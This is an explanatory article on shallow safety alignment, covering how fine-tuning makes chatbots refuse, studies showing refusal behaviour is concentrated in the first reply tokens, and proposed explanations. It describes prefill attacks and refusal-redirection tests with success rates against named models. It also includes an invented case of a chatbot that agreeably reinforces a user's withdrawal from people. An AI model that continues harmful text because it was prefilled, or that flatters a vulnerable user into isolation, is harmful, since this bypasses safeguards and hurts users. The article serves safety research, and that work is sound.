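# Shallow safety alignment and whether chatbot safeguards hold in long, emotional conversations

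## How chatbots are made safe after pretraining, and what "shallow" means

Shallow safety alignment is a weakness in how chatbots are trained to refuse harmful requests. The training mainly changes a model's behaviour over the first few words of its reply and leaves the rest much as it was. Qi, Panda and colleagues named this weakness in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Critics also use "shallow" more loosely, for safeguards that are easy to remove or that cover only the situations developers thought of. This looser sense has become important because some people talk to chatbots about loneliness, grief or suicidal thoughts for weeks, while much safety training and testing deals with one request at a time.

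### From predicting text to refusing

A chatbot starts out as a language model, a program that continues text. It handles text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities. If $x$ is the user's request and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

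$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\;\pi(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

The probability of each token depends on the tokens before it, so an early token influences all the later ones, and much of the argument about shallowness relies on this.

Pretraining produces a base model, whose probabilities are set by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. This does not teach the model to treat a question as a request for an answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models tend to repeat a question, make up further questions, add background, or answer clumsily. If someone asks for detailed instructions on how to break into someone's house, an example from Qi and colleagues, the base model may well provide them, but it may also produce more questions about locks.

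Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller dataset. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests, pair each with a good reply, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each token of that reply more probable. For the break-in request, the good reply is a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, answers this request with a 325-token reply that begins "I cannot fulfill your request".

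The next stage, preference training, uses comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several replies to the same request. For the break-in request, they would presumably rank a refusal above a guide to picking locks, and a polite refusal above a curt one. A separate reward model learns to predict these rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. The engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) lists the narrow population of people who rank replies among the method's limits.

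Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It needs only pairs of replies, and in a typical safety pair, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes it, the preferred reply $y_+$ refuses and the rejected reply $y_-$ contains the harmful content. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

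where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the new model must stay to the frozen one. At the start the two models are identical, both fractions equal 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Take $\beta = 1$ and suppose training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the burglary instructions. The loss drops to about 0.22. Notice that the formula compares whole replies. It has no term for where in the reply the change happens, and a model that becomes much less likely to write the opening word of the instructions has already made the whole set of instructions less likely.

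OLMo 3 is useful for measuring how much these stages improve safety, because its developers released versions of the model from several points in its training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve of them by harmfulness rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. On the SORRY-Bench test set, the base model's rate was 39.0%, compared with 3.9% for the finished instruction-following model and 7.6% for the finished "Think" model, a variant trained for reasoning. The overall improvement was large but not steady. DPO raised the rate in both lines of training, and after the reinforcement learning that followed, both models' rates were still higher than the instruction-following model's rate after SFT alone. Since the versions differ in training data as well as in method, the comparison cannot establish which of the two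 caused these changes.

The methods described so far are all safety training, which changes the model's weights. Developers also put external safeguards around the model. A classifier can block the break-in request before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. For a user in distress, the product may instead show a crisis-line banner, impose a time limit or switch the conversation to another model. Qi and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring depends on the quality of the monitor, which attackers can also fool. Safety training and external safeguards together make up the post-hoc safety controls, which developers add after pretraining.

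The division between the phases is less clear than it used to be. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), leading developers increasingly remove dangerous material from the pretraining text as well. But they still rely heavily on controls added afterward. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for safety and reports that its Beam model refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9% of the time. That figure is an average across conversation turns, so it could be high even if the model did badly in later turns.

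### How researchers came to suspect that tuning is superficial

The suspicion that alignment is shallow began with research on helpfulness. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and replies, with no preference training. Human judges compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of commercial systems, and rated them equal to or better than the answers of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model picks up nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style or format to use with users.

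Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models one token at a time. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 queries. At each position in each answer, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and in its top three in 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic ("Thank", "However") or part of refusals ("cannot", "sorry").

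They also measured the gap with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, $p$ is the tuned model's distribution and $q$ is the base model's. In an invented example, the reply to the break-in request can open only with "I" (as in "I cannot") or "First" (as in "First, check the windows"). The tuned model gives these probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, and the divergence is about 2.16. Later in the reply, the tuned model gives another pair of words probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the base model gives them 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence is about 0.007. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the gap between base and tuned models widest at the start of a reply and shrinking as the reply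 went on.

The base model saw the chat model's own words at every step, and once a reply has begun "I cannot fulfill your", almost any competent predictor of English will continue the refusal. Agreement at the fiftieth token therefore shows that a base model can continue a refusal the chat model began, but not whether it would have begun one itself. Changing only a few tokens can also change behaviour substantially, since a single word such as "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal.

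The superficial alignment hypothesis has had a mixed reception. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early studies showed only that superficial methods go some of the way, without measuring how far. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) complain that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters and critics were often arguing about different things. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the size of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task with access to the model's weights. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that for many hard tasks a pretrained model makes this program short. In their experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, a program of 151 kilobytes was sometimes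 enough for strong performance. But reaching the best scores from a model that had only been pretrained could take programs of up to gigabytes. Post-training cut that size by several orders of magnitude, a large change for a stage the hypothesis calls superficial. They did not test safety, and they write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with safety research.

Qi and colleagues extended the token-by-token comparison to harmful requests and found the same concentration in the opening tokens. They credit both Zhou and Lin. They also mention briefly that safety may have other kinds of depth than the one they measured, such as whether it lasts when someone adapts the model further.

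### Three claims that share a word

That remark deserves more weight than it usually gets, because "shallow" now does duty for at least three different claims.

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when training changes the model's probabilities mainly at the start of the reply. In their extreme example, $h$ is a set of burglary instructions. A developer could reduce the probability of its first token, $\pi(h_1 \mid x)$, to zero while leaving the rest certain once that token is in place. The whole reply then has probability zero, so the model looks perfectly safe, but it will give the rest of the instructions if someone supplies the first token. To test whether safety training mainly affects the start of replies, researchers have to compare the tuned and base models' probabilities at each position, or force a harmful opening and see how the model continues.

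The suppression claim holds that safety training keeps harmful abilities from showing without removing them from the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports the comparison of safety fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around what the model can already do. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, tested the claim in GPT-2 medium, a small and now very old language model. They located stored vectors in its layers that push the output towards insults and obscenities when activated, then applied DPO with 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights, including the toxic vectors, had hardly changed. Every group of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Many tiny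 changes across the layers had together steered the model's internal activity away from the regions that activate the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues could turn the vectors back on and recover the toxic behaviour. This is about as direct as evidence for suppression gets, but it covers only toxic language in one small model that was never a chatbot.

The coverage claim is that safety training works for the short, explicit requests that developers trained and tested on, and fails elsewhere. An early hint of this comes from LIMA, a model whose 1,000 training examples included only 13 partial or full refusals of malicious or toxic requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and Zhou and colleagues noticed that it did worse when the intent was implicit. Thirty prompts are too few to settle the question. LIMA could also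 hold a coherent conversation over several turns although its training data contained no dialogues, which may matter more for long conversations. The ability to converse came almost entirely from pretraining. There is no reason to assume that the ability to converse safely did too, and the 30 sensitive prompts didn't test this because they were single requests.

One of these claims can be true of a model while another is false. A model might keep refusing to give burglary instructions no matter how much of them someone gets it to write, yet fail to recognize the same request when it is framed as a story about a locksmith. Another model might have had no text about nerve agents in its training data, and so have no knowledge of them to suppress, but still flatter a user into a bad decision. Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't support the others unless someone shows that they are connected.

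Strong statements of the complaint tend to conflate these claims. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) compare alignment after pretraining to "putting lipstick on a pig". They regard the current order, abilities first and values second, as a historical accident. Early models were so weak that the pressing need was to make them stronger, and when safety became urgent, developers kept the existing procedure and added a corrective step. They propose building values into the pretraining text itself. As evidence that the current method fails, they cite how easily people jailbreak models (trick them into answering harmful requests) and how fine-tuning can accidentally undo safety. This evidence supports the suppression claim and perhaps the first-tokens claim. They report no experiments of their own and acknowledge that their proposal might not be enough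 alone.

As one step in their proposal, Aydin and colleagues would have existing models rewrite the pretraining text, on the grounds that even a "lipstick" model keeps to its values when nobody is provoking it. That makes their critique harder to apply to emotional conversations, because a lonely person talking to a chatbot isn't provoking it, at least not in the way an attacker would. If such conversations still go wrong, the explanation has to include something besides the model's vulnerability to attack.

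### Harm that no single reply contains

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, sort emotional harms by how long they take to develop. Single-turn harm comes from one bad output, such as a reply that encourages self-harm in a crisis, and existing safety tests mostly look for this kind. Multi-turn harm comes from prolonged exposure, and a reviewer may not be able to flag any single output as wrong. Long-term harm takes longer still and changes what people expect of others, or how far their feelings and judgements remain their own, often without their noticing. The line between the last two is unclear, and the paper's taxonomy table puts both in one column. Its main precedent for gradual harm is a recommendation algorithm that fed a teenager self-harm content, which is only loosely comparable to a chatbot. Still, the distinction between harm from one reply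 and harm that builds up over many is sound. From here on, cumulative harm means harm from a series of replies, none of which need be harmful by itself.

An invented case shows how that can happen. A woman tells a chatbot that she has quarrelled with her sister and can't sleep. The chatbot says this sounds painful and asks what happened. A few days later she says she finds it easier to talk to the chatbot than to her friends, and it replies that it is glad she has somewhere to put her thoughts. The next week she doesn't feel up to a birthday dinner, and it tells her that skipping one evening when she is worn out is all right. Then her sister writes, and the chatbot says she can answer when she feels ready. By the fourth week she has spoken to hardly anyone else for a month, and she tells the chatbot she has dropped her counselling appointments because these talks help more. It replies that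 noticing what helps is a good sign and that she can always go back.

Each of those replies is something a kind friend might say. A reviewer who saw them one at a time, in shuffled order, would probably pass all five, with some hesitation over the last, and a classifier looking for dangerous content would find none. The woman never asked for anything the chatbot had been trained to refuse, so it makes little difference whether that training affects the first three tokens of a reply or the first three hundred. The chatbot was as agreeable on the last evening as on the first, and that was enough to do harm while she was slowly withdrawing. This isn't what researchers call "drift", a gradual change in a model's behaviour during a conversation while its weights stay the same.

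Preference training does not easily detect this. Ifländer and colleagues observe that RLHF optimises what raters can judge, which is the individual response, and that raters reward warmth and agreement. In the DPO formula, $x$ can be an entire conversation instead of a single request. But the rater still compares two candidates for the next reply, and does not find out whether the woman went to the dinner.

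## Measurements of how far into a reply safety training reaches

Qi and colleagues tested whether safety training mostly changes the opening of a reply by comparing the base and chat versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They used requests from HEx-PHI, a test set of 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

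### What a refusal phrase does

The chat models refused in similar words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's chat version opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. This might have been just a habit of style, so Qi and colleagues tested how much depended on the phrase. They started each reply with a refusal phrase and had the base models write the rest.

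Without a supplied opening, the base models had harmfulness rates of 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma). When their replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, close to the 0% and 2.1% of the safety-trained chat versions, which wrote their own openings. This was the most effective phrase tried. With "I apologize" alone, both base models' rates were about 14%.

So a few tokens are enough to get a good score on this test, but that doesn't show that safety training changed only those tokens. To find out where it had changed the models, Qi and colleagues used harmful replies that neither the chat model nor the base model had written. A copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused wrote one for each request. They gave each reply to both models one token at a time and, at every position, computed the KL divergence between the models' predictions for the next token.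 In both model families, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a burglary guide was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's.

Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers when it wrote its own openings. When the reply already contained five harmful tokens, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. That rate rose to 51.5% after ten tokens, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty, so the first five tokens accounted for about three quarters of the total rise. It is hard to say how much safety training contributed to the 43% of cases with no harmful continuation after forty tokens, because the base Llama model, which has no safety training, also gave no harmful answer to 31% of the requests when it wrote its own openings.

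### Why an unlikely reply can have a likely continuation

These results look like a milder version of Qi and colleagues' extreme example, in which training blocks only the first harmful token. Split a harmful reply $h$ after its first $k$ tokens, and its probability is that of the opening times that of the continuation:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_{\le k} \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

The table gives a worked example for the break-in request. Its numbers are invented, except for 0.57, which is the rate Qi and colleagues measured after forty tokens.

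| | Harmful opening | Harmful continuation after that opening | Whole harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Chat model | 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.00057 |

Safety training has made the harmful reply about 950 times less likely. It makes the harmful opening 600 times less likely, but once a reply has opened that way, it makes the rest only about 1.6 times less likely. Someone who tests the chat model with 330 such requests should expect 0.19 harmful replies, and will most likely see none and call the model safe. If all 330 replies already have a harmful opening, the tester should expect 188 harmful replies.

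An ordinary user can't write the opening of the chatbot's reply, but a harmful opening will sometimes turn up by chance because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. With these numbers, a million such requests would produce roughly 570 harmful replies.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, tested whether base models carry on with whatever has begun. They paired each of 256 harmful requests with a refusal and a harmful reply, and recorded the probability that base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. For both refusals and harmful replies, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could usually come next.

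### Repetitions on newer models

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. On harmful requests, the divergence between the chat and base versions fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later. After four harmful tokens, the chat version continued with harmful content in 47.5% of tests, close to the older Llama's 42.1% after five.

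Their data also give a reason to be cautious about the divergence curve. At each position, they counted the tokens that the base model rated as more likely than the chat model did. Between the early and later parts of the reply, the count fell from about 45 to 35 on harmful requests and from about 30 to 25 on harmless ones. (The base model was Llama 3.1 and the chat model was Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.) Lin and colleagues also found the widest gap at the start of replies to ordinary questions. Part of the decline therefore has nothing to do with safety. Lyu and colleagues' probabilities suggest that text gets easier to predict once a reply has taken a direction, and any two competent models will then tend to agree. The continuation tests are better evidence because they measure what the model goes on to write.

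The divergence also declines in diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a reply in any order rather than only from left to right. *A2D* (2025) compared aligned and base versions of these models and found that the divergence faded over the later steps under every strategy tested for choosing which token to fill in next.

Steering the opening of a reply also makes newer models refuse much more often. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a method that mixes in a second model's token scores while the first model writes a reply. On 520 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.5% of the time without the method and 92.7% with a steering depth of three, which seems to mean the first three tokens. A depth of 20 raised this only to 97.3%. The test detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so it provides little information about the text that followed them.

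In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used the longest replies of any of these tests. They had a deliberately misaligned GPT model write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then cut these off at various depths and checked whether the model under test would refuse within the next 50 tokens. After 25 harmful tokens, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

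These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, which look better, because the two tests counted different things. Zhang and colleagues searched for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", so a model that changed the subject or gave a vague answer would count as not refusing. A refusal rate under 10% therefore doesn't imply a harmfulness rate over 90%. Newer models still seem vulnerable. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that even the latest open-weight models it tested tend to continue harmful openings.

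### Models that reason before replying

Many recent models write out their reasoning before replying. This should help, because a model could begin its reasoning with "Okay", notice the problem two paragraphs later, and refuse.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this idea on four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the final reply would be a refusal. Its input was the model's hidden state (the numbers it computes internally) at the first token of the reasoning. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the probe rated the refused request as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word alone was almost useless for predicting refusal. Most of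 the signal appeared at the end of the user's request, before the model had written anything.

The reasoning that followed seldom changed the outcome. Ri and colleagues cut it off after a fifth of its length and generated several final replies from each fragment. Disagreement among the replies was already below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means an even split between refusing and complying. The researchers also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, and reasoning made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They point out that many requests are easy to judge, so an early decision is a fault only when it is wrong and the reasoning doesn't correct it.

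An experiment similar to the refusal-phrase one also works on reasoning models. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model. They compared each one with an ordinary chat model from the same family by tracking a direction in the hidden states that is associated with refusal. The refusal signals in each pair were fairly similar while the models processed a harmful request, but the reasoning model's signal dropped at the first token of its reasoning. Nearly all the reasoning model's replies began with something like "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal.

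When Yang and colleagues made the reasoning begin with a single safety-related word, the harmfulness rate fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-weight Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Longer phrases of up to eight tokens did not consistently lower it further. So replacing the first word can greatly reduce harmfulness, even though the word a model picks for itself predicts very little. If most reasoning starts with "Okay" whatever the outcome, a classifier can learn little from that word. The size of the effect varied between models. Relative to the typical strength of the signal, the gap between reasoning model and chat model widened by 189% in the Llama pair but only 20% in the smaller Qwen pair.

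*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) examined some of the same distilled models and located the failure elsewhere. In the less safe models, the refusal signal built up during the reasoning, held steady, and then collapsed over the last few tokens before the final reply. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking and Phi showed little or no such drop. Yin and colleagues measured the signal with a probe trained on the last layer, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged over all of a model's layers. The signal may drop at the start, recover, and drop again. The location of the failure in these models is unsettled, and "the first few tokens" may be too simple a description.

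Measurements also depend on whether a model's reasoning counts as part of its reply. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* found that when several reasoning models produced harmful content, nearly all of it was in the reasoning, and a refusal often followed. A judge who sees only the final answer would score such a case as safe, but the user would still see the harmful content if the product displays the reasoning.

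Two papers report training that changed models' outputs beyond the first few tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained a model to reason about safety. Its divergence from the base model stayed high deep into the output on safety requests and stayed low on general requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that gives the decision, and then faded. Both papers measured their own methods, and a large divergence shows only that training changed a model, not that it made the model safer. Still, the results are evidence that the concentration of changes in the first few tokens comes from particular training methods and isn't inherent to language models.

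### Does the model still register harm further in?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a chat model that continues a burglary guide still represents the text as harmful internally, without acting on that information. Their evidence relies on a header, a few tokens that the software inserts before every reply to mark the start of the assistant's turn. The user never sees it. In ordinary safety training, refusals come straight after this header, so they guessed that the model's representation of harm might be easiest to find there.

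The researchers tested two versions of a safeguard that inserts the header again in the middle of a harmful reply. One version pauses the reply at intervals, such as every 100 tokens, inserts the header in a side branch and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the original reply and shows the refusal instead. The other version inserts the header without generating any text, reads the model's hidden state at one of the header's tokens, and uses a linear probe to classify the reply so far as harmful or harmless.

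Both worked far better than no intervention. With neither, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four test sets after 500 harmful tokens. With the header inserted and the model free to respond, it refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time, and the probe caught at least 99.7% of cases. Across the open models tested, the probe detected nearly 100% of harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. On held-out data it was more than 99.5% accurate, well ahead of a probe that read the last ordinary token of the reply. Outsiders can't access Claude's hidden states, so only the first version could be used on Claude Sonnet 4, where it brought the refusal rate back to 90% or more.

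Zhang and colleagues describe this as unlocking the model's innate safety alignment. A less flattering reading is that the header makes the model respond as if it were starting a new reply, where safety training has most of its effect. On that reading, the recovered refusals are what we would expect from shallow training. The results for the less well-aligned DeepSeek model also support this reading. The probe still detected harm almost perfectly, but letting the model respond after the header worked less well, so the model could represent harm without being very likely to refuse.

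Some of the probe's success may also come from recognizing GPT's writing style. The misaligned GPT model wrote both the probe's harmful training examples and the long harmful openings in the main test, while the harmless training examples came from other collections. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also cut the success rate of four kinds of adversarial prompt to about 2% on Gemma-2-9B, where Gemma wrote the harmful text. Still, *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests learned surface patterns and did poorly on unfamiliar data. The models themselves did much better when asked directly, and three of them correctly labelled at least 96.5% of the requests in two standard harmful collections.

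Models can evidently tell harmful text from harmless text, but this ability needn't come from safety training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on base models from four families and found that the probes worked about as well on later chat and reasoning versions. A model trained on enormous amounts of fiction, news and court reporting would presumably learn to recognize crimes. Safety training mainly adds a tendency to act on this ability, and the continuation tests suggest that it ties the tendency closely to the start of a reply.

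In a long conversation, the chatbot starts a new reply every time it answers. In the earlier example of the woman who withdrew from her friends and her sister over a month, each reply she received would have begun with a new header. Shallowness within a reply therefore gives no reason to expect the chatbot's safety to get worse from one message to the next. If it does get worse, the cause must be something that carries over between replies, such as the growing conversation history that the model processes before each answer.

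The probes would probably have missed her case, as a content classifier would, because they learned from overtly harmful text. They might also raise false alarms in emotional conversations, where people often talk about death or violence with no harmful purpose. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Zhang and colleagues' probe flagged only 0.4% of such requests with Gemma-2-9B, possibly because it also used the model's reply.

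## Theories of why safety training stops at the first words

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why safety training mainly changes the first words of a reply, even though the formulas for SFT and DPO don't limit the change to those words. Some explanations involve gaps in the training examples, others involve the base model's skill at continuing text, and one involves how training scores harm.

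### What the training examples leave out

Qi and colleagues informally suggest that the training data don't show the model how to recover from a harmful opening. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates replies that people wrote, and nobody naturally starts a burglary guide and then refuses to finish it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs a safe reply with a harmful one, but the harmful reply typically stays harmful to the end, so it doesn't show a recovery either.

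In RLHF the model learns from replies it writes itself. In the earlier break-in example, which used invented numbers, safety training cut the probability of a harmful opening from 0.6 to 0.001. Out of 10,000 practice replies, about 6,000 would open harmfully at the start of training and about ten at the end. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it has few chances to learn to switch to a refusal partway through and receives hardly any penalty for being unable to do so.

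Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, list three causes of shallow safety alignment, without testing them separately. First, people tend to refuse at the beginning of a reply, and the training data reflect this. Second, RLHF and DPO penalise departures from the earlier model, which favours small changes. Third, early tokens steer the rest, so changing the opening is an efficient way to change the whole reply.

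Gu and colleagues, like Qi and colleagues, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opens nearly all its refusals the same way. They attribute this partly to stock phrases in the training data and partly to the reward. A refusal scores well whatever the harmful request was, so the model can reuse one opening for all of them.

### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu and colleagues give a mathematical version of the idea that the base model can already finish a refusal. The intuition is easiest to see in SFT. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, SFT pushes that token's score up with a strength of $1-p$. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.01 as the first word of its reply to the break-in request. The push is then 0.99. A few words later, after "I cannot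 fulfill your", the model might give "request" a probability of 0.98, so the push is only 0.02.

They call the underlying property autoregressive consistency. For any small number $\epsilon$, there is some position $t_c$ after which the base model gives each expected next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$:

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

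The proof assumes that this holds for both the refusals and the harmful replies in the safety data. The next step is to determine how strongly a change in the weights can affect the probabilities at a late position. Weights affect probabilities only through the scores, so the effect depends on how much the weights change the scores and how much the scores change the probabilities.

A matrix $A_t$ records how much each probability changes when each score changes. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, the size of this matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) satisfies

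$$\|A_t\|^2 \le 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \le 1-(1-\epsilon)^2 < 2\epsilon$$

When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely matter. For the other link, Lyu and colleagues assume that the sensitivity of the scores to the weights never exceeds a constant $C$. Multiplying the two gives a limit on the gradient, the rate at which the late probabilities respond to the weights $\theta$:

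$$\|\nabla_\theta \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The gradient of the SFT loss at that position is the gradient of the correct token's probability divided by that probability, so its norm can't exceed $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$. DPO's gradient combines such terms for the refusal and the harmful reply, and a similar limit applies.

The first update hardly changes the late probabilities, so they remain nearly as concentrated as before, and the same argument applies to the next update with a slightly larger $\epsilon$. Lyu and colleagues repeat this for a fixed number of updates. If the steps are small enough, the trained model's late predictions stay within a chosen distance of the base model's. Training can then change the model mainly at the opening, where the base model's probability was still split between "I cannot" and "First, check the windows".

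### How much the theorem explains

The factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 0.2 when $\epsilon = 0.02$ and 1 when $\epsilon = 0.5$, where it suppresses nothing. The limit stops being informative well before that, because the size of $A_t$ can never exceed 0.5 and $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ reaches 0.5 at $\epsilon = 1/8$. The theorem therefore restricts late learning only where the base model gives the expected token a probability above 87.5%.

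The average probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured levelled off at around 0.5. They call this evidence for a "soft" analogue of their assumption and say it doesn't literally verify the assumption. An average of 0.5 could still include many near-certain words, such as "request" in the example, and a few open choices. The theorem could then apply to the near-certain words, but not to the late part of a reply as a whole.

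The limit on step size is also restrictive. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.02$ and the late predictions may move by 0.1. If the early scores respond to the weights no more strongly than the late ones, the theorem's conditions allow any early probability to move by at most about 0.15. Real safety training changes the first words' probabilities far more than that. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training succeeds at the early positions, and their proof covers SFT and DPO but not RLHF. They therefore prove only that near-certainty keeps small amounts of training from changing late predictions much. It remains a plausible conjecture that this is the main reason safety training is shallow in real chatbots.

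Another gap is that the theorem limits each token's contribution to the SFT gradient separately. For 300 late tokens at $\epsilon = 0.02$, the combined limit is about $61C$, compared with about $7C$ for five opening tokens. The theorem therefore does not rule out late tokens having more combined influence than the opening ones, even if each contributes little.

Many of the training pushes on later words probably cancel out. Suppose that half of all refusals continue "I cannot fulfill" with "your" and half with "this", and the base model already gives each word a probability of 0.5. The two halves push equally hard in opposite directions, so the net effect is zero even though the base model is far from certain. The pushes on the opening words don't cancel, because nearly every refusal pushes towards the same "I cannot", as the regularity that Gu and colleagues found would suggest. This version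 of the argument only needs the base model's probabilities to match how often each word comes next in refusals, which is a much weaker requirement than near-certainty. Lyu and colleagues don't prove it, but it fits their measurements better than their own theorem does.

Autoregressive consistency also suggests that a harmful phrase should redirect a reply at any point. To test this, Lyu and colleagues cut refusals off at random positions, inserted the beginning of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B failed to return to a refusal in more than 75% of cases. Even ten harmful tokens inserted well into a refusal could redirect the reply. Lyu and colleagues counted any continuation without a stock refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens as a failure, so the results probably overstate how often the models gave useful harmful content. Still, a safe opening evidently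 doesn't guarantee a safe reply if harmful text is inserted later.

### Does the learning signal fade with distance?

According to Bach and colleagues, late positions are incompletely trained because autoregressive training itself sends weaker gradients to later tokens. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which they say dilutes the gradient as it passes through the model's attention computations. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the computations behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes mainly to its own term.

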